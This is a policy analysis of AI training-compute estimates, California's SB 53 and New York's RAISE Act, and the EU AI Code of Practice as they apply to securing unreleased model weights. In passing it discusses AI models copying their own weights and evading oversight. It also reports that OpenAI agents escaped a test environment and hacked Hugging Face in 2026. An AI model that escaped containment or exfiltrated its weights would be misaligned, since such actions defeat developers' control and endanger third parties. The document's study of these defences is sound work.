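Few developers publish how much compute they used to train their models, but many publish enough to estimate it. Training on one token takes about six operations for every weight in use, two to make the prediction and four to work out how the weight should change. The total is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights in use per token and D is the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same as Meta's figure.

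Most recent open models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of Llama's, even though DeepSeek-V3 is the larger model.

OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed of about 10^15 operations per second, the total was 3 × 10^24 operations. The estimate for Mistral comes from outside guesses based on reported spending, and the estimates for the closed models of Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba come from outside judgements of their size and hardware. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at the same 40% would reach 10^26 operations in about a month.

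In the table, "est." marks entries based on estimates. The small US laboratory is Arcee AI. Revenue figures are for 2025, the year whose revenue counts under SB 53 in 2026.

| Developer | Training compute, in operations | Revenue | SB 53 weight-security duty | EU security duty | Signed the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B); newer closed models above 10^26 (est.) | Over $100 billion | Yes (est.) | Yes | No |
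| Mistral | 2 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2, est.) | Under $500 million (est.) | No (est.) | Yes (est.) | Yes |
| NVIDIA | 1.8 × 10^25 (Nemotron-4 340B, est.) | Over $100 billion | No (est.) | Yes, for models of this size (est.) | No |
| OpenAI | 3 × 10^24 (gpt-oss-120b, est.); closed models above 10^26 (est.) | Over $10 billion | Yes, but not for gpt-oss (est.) | Yes, but not for gpt-oss (est.) | Yes |
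| Alibaba | 4.8 × 10^24 (Qwen3-235B, est.); closed Qwen3-Max above 10^25 (est.) | Over $100 billion | No (est.) | For Qwen3-Max only (est.) | No |
| Xiaomi | 2.4 × 10^24 (MiMo-V2-Flash, est.) | Over $50 billion | No (est.) | No (est.) | No |
| DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3, est.) | Not published | No (est.) | No (est.) | No |
| Moonshot AI | 3.0 × 10^24 (Kimi K2, est.) | Under $500 million (est.) | No (est.) | No (est.) | No |
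| Arcee AI | 1.3 × 10^24 (Trinity Large, est.) | Under $500 million (est.) | No (est.) | No (est.) | No |

The models in the table date from 2024 to early 2026, and most of these developers have since released newer ones whose training compute is harder to estimate. The estimates based on tokens also leave out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so they are closer to minimums. A "no" in the EU column is therefore less certain than one in the California column. A model that uses as many weights per token as DeepSeek-V3 would pass the EU's threshold with about 45 trillion training tokens, but would need about 450 trillion to pass California's. The Chinese laboratories could well have passed the EU's threshold by now, but pre-training alone is unlikely to have taken them past California's.

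The "yes" entries for NVIDIA and Mistral are based on models the companies have already published. Those models show that both companies train at that scale, so an unreleased successor could fall under the duty.

DeepSeek's revenue under SB 53 is uncertain because the law's affiliate rule would also count fees earned by High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund controlled by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. A fund with $10 billion under management that earned 50% in a year and kept a fifth of the gain would take in $1 billion. DeepSeek might then meet the revenue test even with no sales of its own, although it would still have to cross the training threshold of 10^26 operations.

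Outsiders can't check most of these numbers, and regulators may not be able to either. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers themselves declare, and they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. Uuk (2026) summarised the letter in November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. California's statute asks its Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered, but for now it too depends on developers to count honestly.

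### How far California can reach a foreign developer

SB 53 applies to a "person" who trains a frontier model, and doesn't require that person to have an office in California, do business there or offer the model to Californians. On the estimates above, none of the foreign developers in the table has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so whether the law covers them doesn't yet matter in practice. It would if Alibaba or Xiaomi passed that threshold, since both have far more than $500 million in revenue.

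A foreign company could argue that the duty does not apply to it, because California courts presume that a state statute does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature makes that clear. A developer in Hangzhou or Beijing trains its models and guards its weights entirely abroad. The Attorney General could reply that the company offers its models in California and that part of the duty is to publish a document for the public, including Californians.

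The other defence is that a California court has no power over the company. The US Constitution generally requires that the defendant deliberately directed its activities at the state and that the claim relates to those activities. Mistral could hardly make this argument because it has an office in Palo Alto, and Alibaba would also struggle because it sells cloud services in the United States. A developer that only uploads weights to a public site, where Californians download them like anyone else, would have a much stronger case.

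In 2023, the Supreme Court made a broader constitutional objection harder to win when it upheld a California law on how farmers in other states raise pigs (*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*). But that law applied to pork sold in California, and SB 53's duty to secure unreleased weights is not similarly tied to sales there.

Even if California won a judgment, a company with no assets in the United States could ignore it. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The EU has more leverage, since it can order a model off its market and impose larger fines.

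## What does SB 53 require for unreleased weights?

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe publicly how it protects its unreleased weights, and to do what it describes. The act sets no minimum level of protection. Weight security is one of ten subjects the developer must cover in its "frontier AI framework", a published document on how it manages catastrophic risks. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without real human supervision, or escaping control. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial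 Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

### The clause, phrase by phrase

Section 22757.12(a)(7), as enacted by the California Legislature, covers "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" these practices. That verb is loose, so a few paragraphs of principles might satisfy it, but a framework that left out weight security would not comply.

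The act does not define "cybersecurity practices". The phrase clearly covers encryption, access controls and network monitoring, but it is less clear whether it covers data centre guards or staff background checks. The act defines a framework as "technical and organizational protocols", which favours a broad reading, and a developer that describes its firewall has little reason to leave out physical security.

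The term "model weights" does not cover training data or source code. Read literally, it also excludes the extra numbers that a developer saves with each checkpoint, because the model does not use them to turn inputs into outputs.

The clause may not cover early checkpoints, because it applies only to the weights of frontier models, and a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, the checkpoints from the first third have not passed that threshold, so their weights are arguably not yet those of a frontier model. But the company is already a frontier developer by then, and a court that construed the act liberally could include the early checkpoints. This possible gap matters less because a thief would usually prefer later checkpoints.

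The act does not define "unreleased" either. The word describes whether the weights have been released yet, regardless of the developer's plans. If a company has announced that anyone can download a model next Tuesday, the weights are still unreleased today.

"Modification" covers tampering, and "transfer" covers copying the files out, even if the developer keeps the original. The clause does not mention access, although the act's definition of a critical safety incident lists unauthorised access to weights alongside modification and exfiltration. An intruder who ran a model on the developer's own machines, without copying or changing anything, would have accessed the weights but might not have transferred them.

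The clause does not limit the developer's freedom to publish, because the developer can authorise a transfer. But an employee who uploads the files a week early without permission makes an unauthorised transfer.

"Internal or external parties" covers employees, contractors, criminals and foreign intelligence services. It is doubtful whether the phrase also covers the model itself. An AI agent with access to the developer's systems could in principle copy its own weights, but lawyers normally use "party" for a person or an organisation. A developer should probably address the risk of self-copying anyway, because the tenth item on the list covers internal use of frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

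### A duty without a minimum standard

SB 53 requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, but it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared this analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025.

Suppose one company writes that only staff who need the weights can access them. A second writes that nobody can copy the weights without the approval of two colleagues, and that outside specialists try to break in twice a year. Both have published a description, but the second company violates the act if it skips one of its break-in tests, while the first can comply without ever running one. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the second company to promise less.

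Some parts of the act do discourage thin frameworks. The first item on the list requires the developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices, so a framework that ignored all of them would look bare. Customers, journalists and rival companies can also read and compare what developers publish. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from the office of Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote the bill, made this the main contrast with the EU, where companies disclose their security plans privately to a government agency. Wiener's office conceded that SB 53's disclosures are "more high level", and public comparison will have little effect if companies publish too little detail to compare.

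The largest developers had already made security commitments voluntarily, and the act makes it riskier to break them. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing in a letter quoted in the committee's analysis that without it companies might feel pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It also praised the bill for relying on disclosure and avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

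### How the published text binds the developer

A large frontier developer must write, implement and comply with its framework, and publish it on its website. Failing to follow the framework is a violation even if no one steals anything. A developer that did everything it promised in the framework has not broken this part of the act if a skilled attacker steals its weights. According to Wiener's office, the bill created no new liability for harms that AI systems cause.

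The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, so a company could weaken its weight security up to 30 days before telling the public.

In the weeks before an open release, a developer often needs to send the weights to outside parties such as the hosting site and the makers of software that will run the model on launch day. If its framework promises that the weights never leave its own systems, the developer has to amend the framework or break it. Describing the release procedure in the framework from the start avoids both.

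Developers may redact the published document where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Weight security is an obvious candidate for redaction, since a detailed account of the defences would help an attacker. Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce wanted the act to exempt sensitive information from disclosure entirely and argued that requiring developers to justify redactions was a worse solution, but the legislature kept the redaction rule.

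A redacted commitment seems to bind the developer as much as a published one, because the developer must comply with the framework itself, and the redacted copy is only its published version. But people outside the company can't easily check whether the developer is keeping such a commitment. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such provision, so the Attorney General would have to rely on general investigative powers such as subpoenas.

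The act also bars a large frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it implements its framework or whether it complies with it. This does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that publishes a strong description of its weight security but never puts it into practice could therefore violate the act twice, by failing to comply with its framework and by misleading the public.

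Evidence of a violation would most likely come from an employee. SB 53 protects employees who tell the Attorney General that their company has violated the act, if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who guards weights would probably qualify, and would not have to show that any harm is near. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update. The act does not protect contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill in its last weeks, although outside specialists often test a company's security.

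Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. The act does not explain how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a year without promised monitoring is one violation or hundreds. For the smallest companies the duty covers, which have revenue just above $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Business groups nevertheless called the figure excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and unsuccessfully asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes before the state could sue.

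### From SB 1047 to the narrower wording

SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024, went much further than SB 53. Before training a model, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down completely and "reasonable" cybersecurity protections that suited the risk and took sophisticated attackers into account. A developer with poor security would have broken the law regardless of what it had written about its security.

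According to the committee's analysis, a new state board would have overseen the rules. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused death, bodily injury or certain other harms, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it for a first offence, and 30% for later offences. For a model at the bill's threshold of $100 million in training cost, those maximums are $10 million and $30 million.

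Open-weight developers objected most to the shutdown duty, because they cannot turn off copies on other people's machines. Wiener amended the bill in 2024 so that the duty applied only to models the developer controlled. This resolved that specific objection, but opponents, including Meta and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, also feared liability for what others did with altered copies. Li argued that the bill would discourage open development. The amended security duty was easier to reconcile with open release, because it was also limited to copies under the developer's control.

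Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, which the committee's analysis quotes at length, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Open models were hardly part of his objection. He then appointed a working group to advise him, led by Fei-Fei Li and two others. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

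Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, five months before the report, and later amendments added some of the report's recommendations. According to the committee's analysis, amendments also removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The business groups complained that the revenue threshold exempted dangerous models from small companies, and cited DeepSeek. They had a point about weight security, because a company with $400 million in revenue does not have to describe how it guards its weights, even for a model well past 10^26 operations.

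The committee's analysis does not explain the word "unreleased". It repeats the clause once in its summary of the bill, but its explanation of the framework describes safeguards that protect "model weights from unauthorized access or modification". This wording omits "unreleased" and replaces "transfer" with "access". The staff may have been paraphrasing, since nothing in the passage suggests they thought either change mattered. The natural explanation for "unreleased" is that legislators did not want developers to have to secure files that anyone could already download.

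The same business groups wanted the bill to treat open models more clearly. They asked it to state that a developer's duties did not extend to models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified, and to reflect "downstream developers and open-source models". LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records no amendment after 5 September, six days before the hearing. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the final text 29 to 8 the next day.

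### What companies have written about their weights

The company frameworks compared below date from 2025, before the act made them compulsory, and several companies have since revised theirs. Their wording on weights varies a great deal. Google, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and NVIDIA have all released some open weights.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 bases its security recommendations on the five security levels in RAND's 2024 study of weight theft. These range from level 1, meant to stop amateurs, to level 5, meant to stop the best-resourced states. Google recommends protection roughly in line with level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and level 3 or 4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research.

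OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out types of control for models that reach its "High" capability threshold, including layered defences, access only for staff who need it, continuous monitoring and outside audits. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI instead claimed a result, saying its security was sufficient to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models.

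Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 centers on the decision to release a model. If a model reaches the "high" risk threshold, Meta keeps it in-house, limits access to a core research team and protects it against hacking and theft. At the "critical" threshold, Meta stops development, limits access to a small number of experts and protects the model as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. NVIDIA, which SB 53 probably does not cover, published a voluntary document the same year. In it, NVIDIA commits to initially limiting access to a model's weights to essential personnel if the model shows frontier capabilities before deployment.

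Some of these promises would be easier to enforce than others. RAND's study lists measures for each level, so an investigator could compare Google's practice with them, although "roughly in line" leaves room for argument. An investigator could check OpenAI's controls one at a time. xAI's claim is the boldest, because a successful theft by an ordinary criminal gang would be strong evidence against it. Meta could defend its "critical" commitment most easily, by arguing that a missing control was not commercially practicable.

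Most of these documents also tie the companies' firmest security commitments to dangerous capabilities, whereas SB 53 bases the duty on training compute and requires the framework to cover all of a large developer's frontier models. A company that describes its security only for models above a risk threshold has arguably not described how it secures the unreleased weights below that threshold, which are the ones it is most likely to publish.

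None of the five companies appears to have set a separate level of protection for weights it intends to publish. This matters in practice for xAI, because Elon Musk said in August 2025 that the company would publish Grok 3's weights in about six months, and outside estimates put the model's training above 10^26 operations. Despite that promise, xAI's framework had to cover the weights for as long as the company held them back after 1 January 2026.

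### Enforcement so far

No public case has yet tested the weight clause. The closest thing to a test of the act's central mechanism is an allegation about a different promise. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that the Midas Project, a watchdog group that supported SB 53 in the legislature, had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. The group compared OpenAI's conduct with the company's own text, and anyone bringing a complaint about weight security would have to do the same.

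California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is investigating OpenAI on other grounds. After OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, he opened a formal investigation, and around the end of September he served a subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at the company, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

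He sued on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment. The dispute is about how the company contained its models, not about weight theft. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The court has not yet ruled.

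The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its nuisance statute, but not SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the same two grounds. The choice is understandable because Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. SB 53 provides for neither, and its remedy is a capped penalty.

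SB 53 leaves these older laws in place, since it states that its duties are cumulative and do not limit other remedies. The older laws can therefore still apply to open-weight developers that fall below SB 53's thresholds. A small laboratory that falsely told customers it guarded its unreleased weights closely could face a claim of deceptive business practice, whatever its revenue or training compute.

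Wiener told a conference in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law, and predicted that third-party audits might return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). Audits would affect how the weight clause works more than a higher penalty would, because no independent party currently has to check that a developer's security matches its description.

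The Department of Technology's yearly review deals only with the definitions that determine which developers the act covers, so it will not settle what "unreleased" means.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to describe "reasonable" cybersecurity protections against unauthorised access and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. That wording was close to SB 1047's and gave courts a standard for judging a developer's protections. The bill also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted while it awaited the governor's decision.

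Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. The final law has a clause on unreleased weights that matches California's. Its penalties are much lower than in the first version, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike California, New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, which could matter because its staff will be responsible for reading the frameworks.

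Illinois's SB 315 also has a matching clause. A developer that describes its weight security for California can probably reuse most of that description in the other two states.

### Federal attempts to displace state law

The federal government has tried for more than a year to override state AI laws, but Congress has not passed a statute that does so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

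An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but it can pressure a state to change it. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to do this.

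The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026, is the most direct threat to SB 53's weight clause. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that their earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years. The introduced bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

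The clause requires publishing a description of weight security, which looks like the kind of risk-transparency rule the bill targets. The word "new" might spare laws already in force when the bill passed, but the bill might still block California from adding a minimum standard later.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary, but not the full text, of a different version that would set a federal floor. It would preempt state laws that protect the public less well than the federal act and leave stronger ones in place. SB 53's weight clause could be preempted under a floor because it sets no standard, which is also why developers found it acceptable. A federal rule that required even modest protection for weights would be stronger.

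Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the party as eager to use them on technology policy but without an agreed plan for AI. On 22 November, the bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states room to govern how people use AI, while Washington oversees risks of national and international scope (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Weight security fits the federal role better than the state one. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who opposes broad federal pre-emption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Washington (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

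SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, but only for incident reports. A developer could not use this option to replace its description of how it secures unreleased weights.

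## What does the EU Code require for unreleased weights?

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to give the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, an "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection. California's SB 53 instead lets a developer choose its own level of security, which it must then keep to. A provider that published an honest description of weak defences could therefore comply with SB 53 and still break the EU rule. The Code makes "adequate" more specific by defining the attackers a signatory must be able to stop and listing 25 security objectives, each with a method for reaching it.

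### The duty in the Act

The Act mentions model weights in its preamble but not in Article 55. The preamble's numbered recitals guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. *Recital 115* lists the threats a provider should consider: accidental leakage, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. It suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets", for instance through security policies and controls on who can enter a building or log in to a system. *Recital 114* adds that the security duty is the same whether the provider supplies the model on its own or inside a product.

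Recital 115 of the AI Act calls for protection along the entire model lifecycle, "if appropriate". The Commission's 2025 guidelines count that lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, which would include checkpoints saved during training. A company could argue that the Act excludes research and development on models that have not reached the market. No court has ruled on this question, which matters for unreleased weights because they exist mostly before a launch.

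Commitment 6 of the Code is one way to meet the duty. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written by independent drafters and hosted by the European Commission, states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Under Article 55, providers can rely on a code of practice only until a European harmonised standard exists. A provider that meets that standard will be legally presumed to comply.

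Signatories commit to adequately protecting their models and physical infrastructure, so that the systemic risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft are "acceptable". The commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

The word "acceptable" links the security requirements to the rest of the chapter. Under Commitment 4, a signatory defines risk levels, mainly by what a model can do, and continues development only while the risk is acceptable. If a thief with the weights could do unacceptable harm, the signatory has to strengthen its security before continuing, even if it already has every listed control in place.

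The commitment generally covers the versions of a model that together create the risk. These include the most advanced version and any version of it with few or no safety measures, so a developer must also protect any test version it built without refusals.

### The Security Goal and its minimum attackers

Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to write a Security Goal stating which attackers its security is meant to withstand. The goal must cover outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects, given its models' current and likely future capabilities. The measure introduces this list with "including", which the Code's glossary defines as setting a minimum, so a signatory cannot drop either of the two named groups.

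The outside group is roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on a single operation. It already has major attack infrastructure, such as a network of hijacked computers, but no access to the target. Ten people on EUR 150,000 a year cost EUR 750,000 over six months, which leaves little of the budget for bribes or for buying undisclosed software flaws. The description fits a well-run criminal gang but not an intelligence service, which would be more capable.

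For signatories of the Code, insiders include senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have taken a job at the company, as well as AI models that try to copy their own weights. SB 53 refers to "internal or external parties", which leaves it unclear whether a model counts.

The definition of insider threats ends with "accidental model leakage", although the rest of it describes hostile operations. Signatories must therefore plan for mistakes by their own staff as well as for theft.

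The Code's minimum list of threats does not include states. A signatory has to add them only if it expects them to attack. A company with one of the world's strongest models could hardly claim not to expect this, but it makes the first judgement itself.

### The RAND levels behind the definition

The Code's definition of outside attackers comes almost word for word from *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND's 2024 study of weight theft, with euros in place of dollars. RAND described five categories of attacker and a matching security level for each. A developer at a given level can probably stop attackers in that category and any weaker one.

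| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten | Several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

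The figures for people, time and budget describe typical attackers and are not strict cut-offs. The budget grows a thousandfold from level 3 to level 5, and the attackers also gain things money cannot easily buy, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. RAND thought no developer could reach level 5 soon, and that getting there would take years of work with help from national security agencies.

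RAND identified 38 ways attackers could get model weights, from bribing staff to exploiting flaws in the software that runs the model, and set out defences for each security level. Its most urgent advice was to keep all copies on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access, harden the software that can access the weights, guard against insider threats and adopt confidential computing. The Code's list of controls includes most of these measures.

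The study is neutral on open weights. It advises developers that have weights to protect and does not address which models they should publish. Its five security levels depend on the attacker, and none is lighter for a model that its owner plans to publish, even within a month.

### How the wording changed between drafts

The drafters worked for nine months and published three drafts before the final text. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, and the final text has ten such commitments. The law firm Freshfields, comparing the two versions, described the change as significant streamlining. By the third draft, the drafters had also replaced numerical performance indicators with sharper reporting duties.

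The third draft's security commitment would have required signatories to meet at least RAND's security level 3 or an equivalent, and to work towards level 4 or 5. It covered unreleased "associated assets", such as training code and algorithmic insights, as well as weights.

The final version of the Code no longer requires RAND's security level 3. It cites the RAND study once, as an example of guidance that signatories can compare their defences with when they report to the AI Office. The minimum is about the same, because signatories must still defend against level 3 attackers. The bigger loss is that they no longer have named higher levels to work towards. Beyond the minimum, the Code now refers to "other expected threat actors", which each signatory interprets for itself.

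A written definition does have an advantage over a reference to RAND's levels. RAND could revise those levels at any time, and European companies' commitments would have changed whenever RAND changed a document that no European body controls.

The final Code drops almost all mention of associated assets. Its glossary still includes them in the definition of exfiltration, but its listed controls protect only model parameters, the Code's term for weights. Recital 115 of the Act also mentions algorithms and data sets. A signatory could therefore carry out every control and still leave its training methods exposed, which regulators might not consider adequate under the Act.

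### Controls on stored weights

Measure 6.2 commits signatories to the controls listed in Appendix 4 of the chapter. Ten of the 25 objectives deal directly with the weights, and six of those mainly concern where the files are and who can access them.

A signatory keeps a secure internal registry of every device and location where it stores the weights, so that it can account for all copies. A company can't guard or delete a copy it has forgotten, and developers accumulate so many checkpoints, compressed copies and test versions that they could lose track of some. The objective covers all copies "across all devices and locations", including those outside the developer's own buildings.

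The Code requires access management on every device that stores weights, with an alert when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, meaning one the company's security staff do not administer, such as a private laptop or USB drive. The access rules stop most attempts, and the alert gives the company a chance to react to the rest while the files are still on one machine.

**Encryption.** Signatories must encrypt the weights in transit and in storage "as appropriate", with at least 256-bit security, so that someone who steals a disk or taps a network cable gets only scrambled data. Guessing a 256-bit key would take more than 10^51 years on average, even at a billion billion tries a second, so attackers try to steal the key instead. The Code therefore requires signatories to keep keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that stores secrets apart from the main processor and can refuse to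 release them if somebody has altered the machine's start-up software.

A computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. Signatories allow this only for legitimate purposes and only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Otherwise, a program could leave a readable copy in a temporary file, and a thief could later take that copy without accessing the encrypted original.

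Confidential computing protects weights while the model is running. Ordinary encryption doesn't help at that stage because the processor needs them unencrypted. The chip sets aside an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, which the operating system and the machine's administrators cannot read. Before the chip receives the decryption key, it produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, and a key server checks that record against the version it expects. Even an intruder with full control of the server, or a dishonest employee of a cloud company, would not see the weights.

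The Code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate". Signatories will probably rely on this qualification most during training, because confidential computing is harder to use across thousands of chips that constantly exchange data than on a few machines running a finished model.

**Physical access.** Only staff who need to be there may enter data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and the signatory regularly inspects the sites for unauthorised people and devices. These measures guard against someone walking out with a drive or plugging in a device that records traffic.

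### Controls on the software and people that use weights

Most employees and many programs reach the weights only through other software. The remaining four of the ten objectives cover these routes, which the Code calls interfaces.

Signatories give access to unreleased weights only to the software and people that need it, enforce this with multi-factor authentication (a password plus, for example, a physical key), and review who and what has access at least every six months. Without these reviews, a researcher who moved to another project could still open the files months later, and so could anyone who had stolen that researcher's login. Signatories also have security staff examine the code of every interface that touches the weights, or run automated reviews to the standard they use for their other sensitive code.

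Output rate limits slow the theft of model weights. A server that answers users' questions only needs to send out text, which takes up far less data than the model. Suppose a server produces 1,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, and the developer caps its outgoing traffic at that rate. An intruder who controlled the server would need more than 400 days to send out a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, which is 140 gigabytes. Compressing the weights to 4 bits would cut this to about 100 days, and users would get no answers in the meantime. The Code lets the signatory choose the rate.

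Some engineers need to handle the raw weight files, and no rate limit can apply to them, so the Code limits how many people have such access.

Four objectives concern insiders. Signatories run background checks on employees and contractors who have access to unreleased weights, might reasonably obtain it, or could reach the systems that grant it. The checks are meant to catch people who seek a job in order to steal. Employment and data-protection law in several EU countries limits what an employer may ask, so the checks may be less thorough in Paris than in San Francisco. Signatories also train staff to recognise and report insider threats.

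The other two insider controls concern the models. Signatories run them in sandboxes, closed environments such as virtual machines, to keep a model that writes and runs code from reaching its own weight files or sending them elsewhere. They also check training data for signs of tampering, because someone can sabotage a model by planting examples in the data, without access to its weights.

None of the 25 objectives requires signatories to check that stored weights are unchanged, for example by comparing hashes. SB 53's clause explicitly covers unauthorised modification.

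### General security and outside checks

Four general objectives are ordinary security practice at large companies. Signatories restrict network access, filter email for phishing, set rules on removable media and install software updates promptly. Their networks use 802.1x, a standard that blocks a device from connecting until it has identified itself, and a "zero trust" design, which doesn't trust a device just because it is on the office network. These measures help protect weights because thieves often start with an ordinary employee's computer and work towards the valuable files from there.

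The last seven objectives are meant to check whether the defences work. Signatories hire outside specialists for regular security reviews, carry out frequent red-teaming (staged attacks by friendly experts) and pay members of the public who report flaws in their public-facing systems. They also test the integrity of their staff from time to time. The Code does not define this test, which might include something like a staged bribe. Signatories give outsiders a secure way to report problems, install detection software on all networks and devices, and maintain a team that responds to its warnings.

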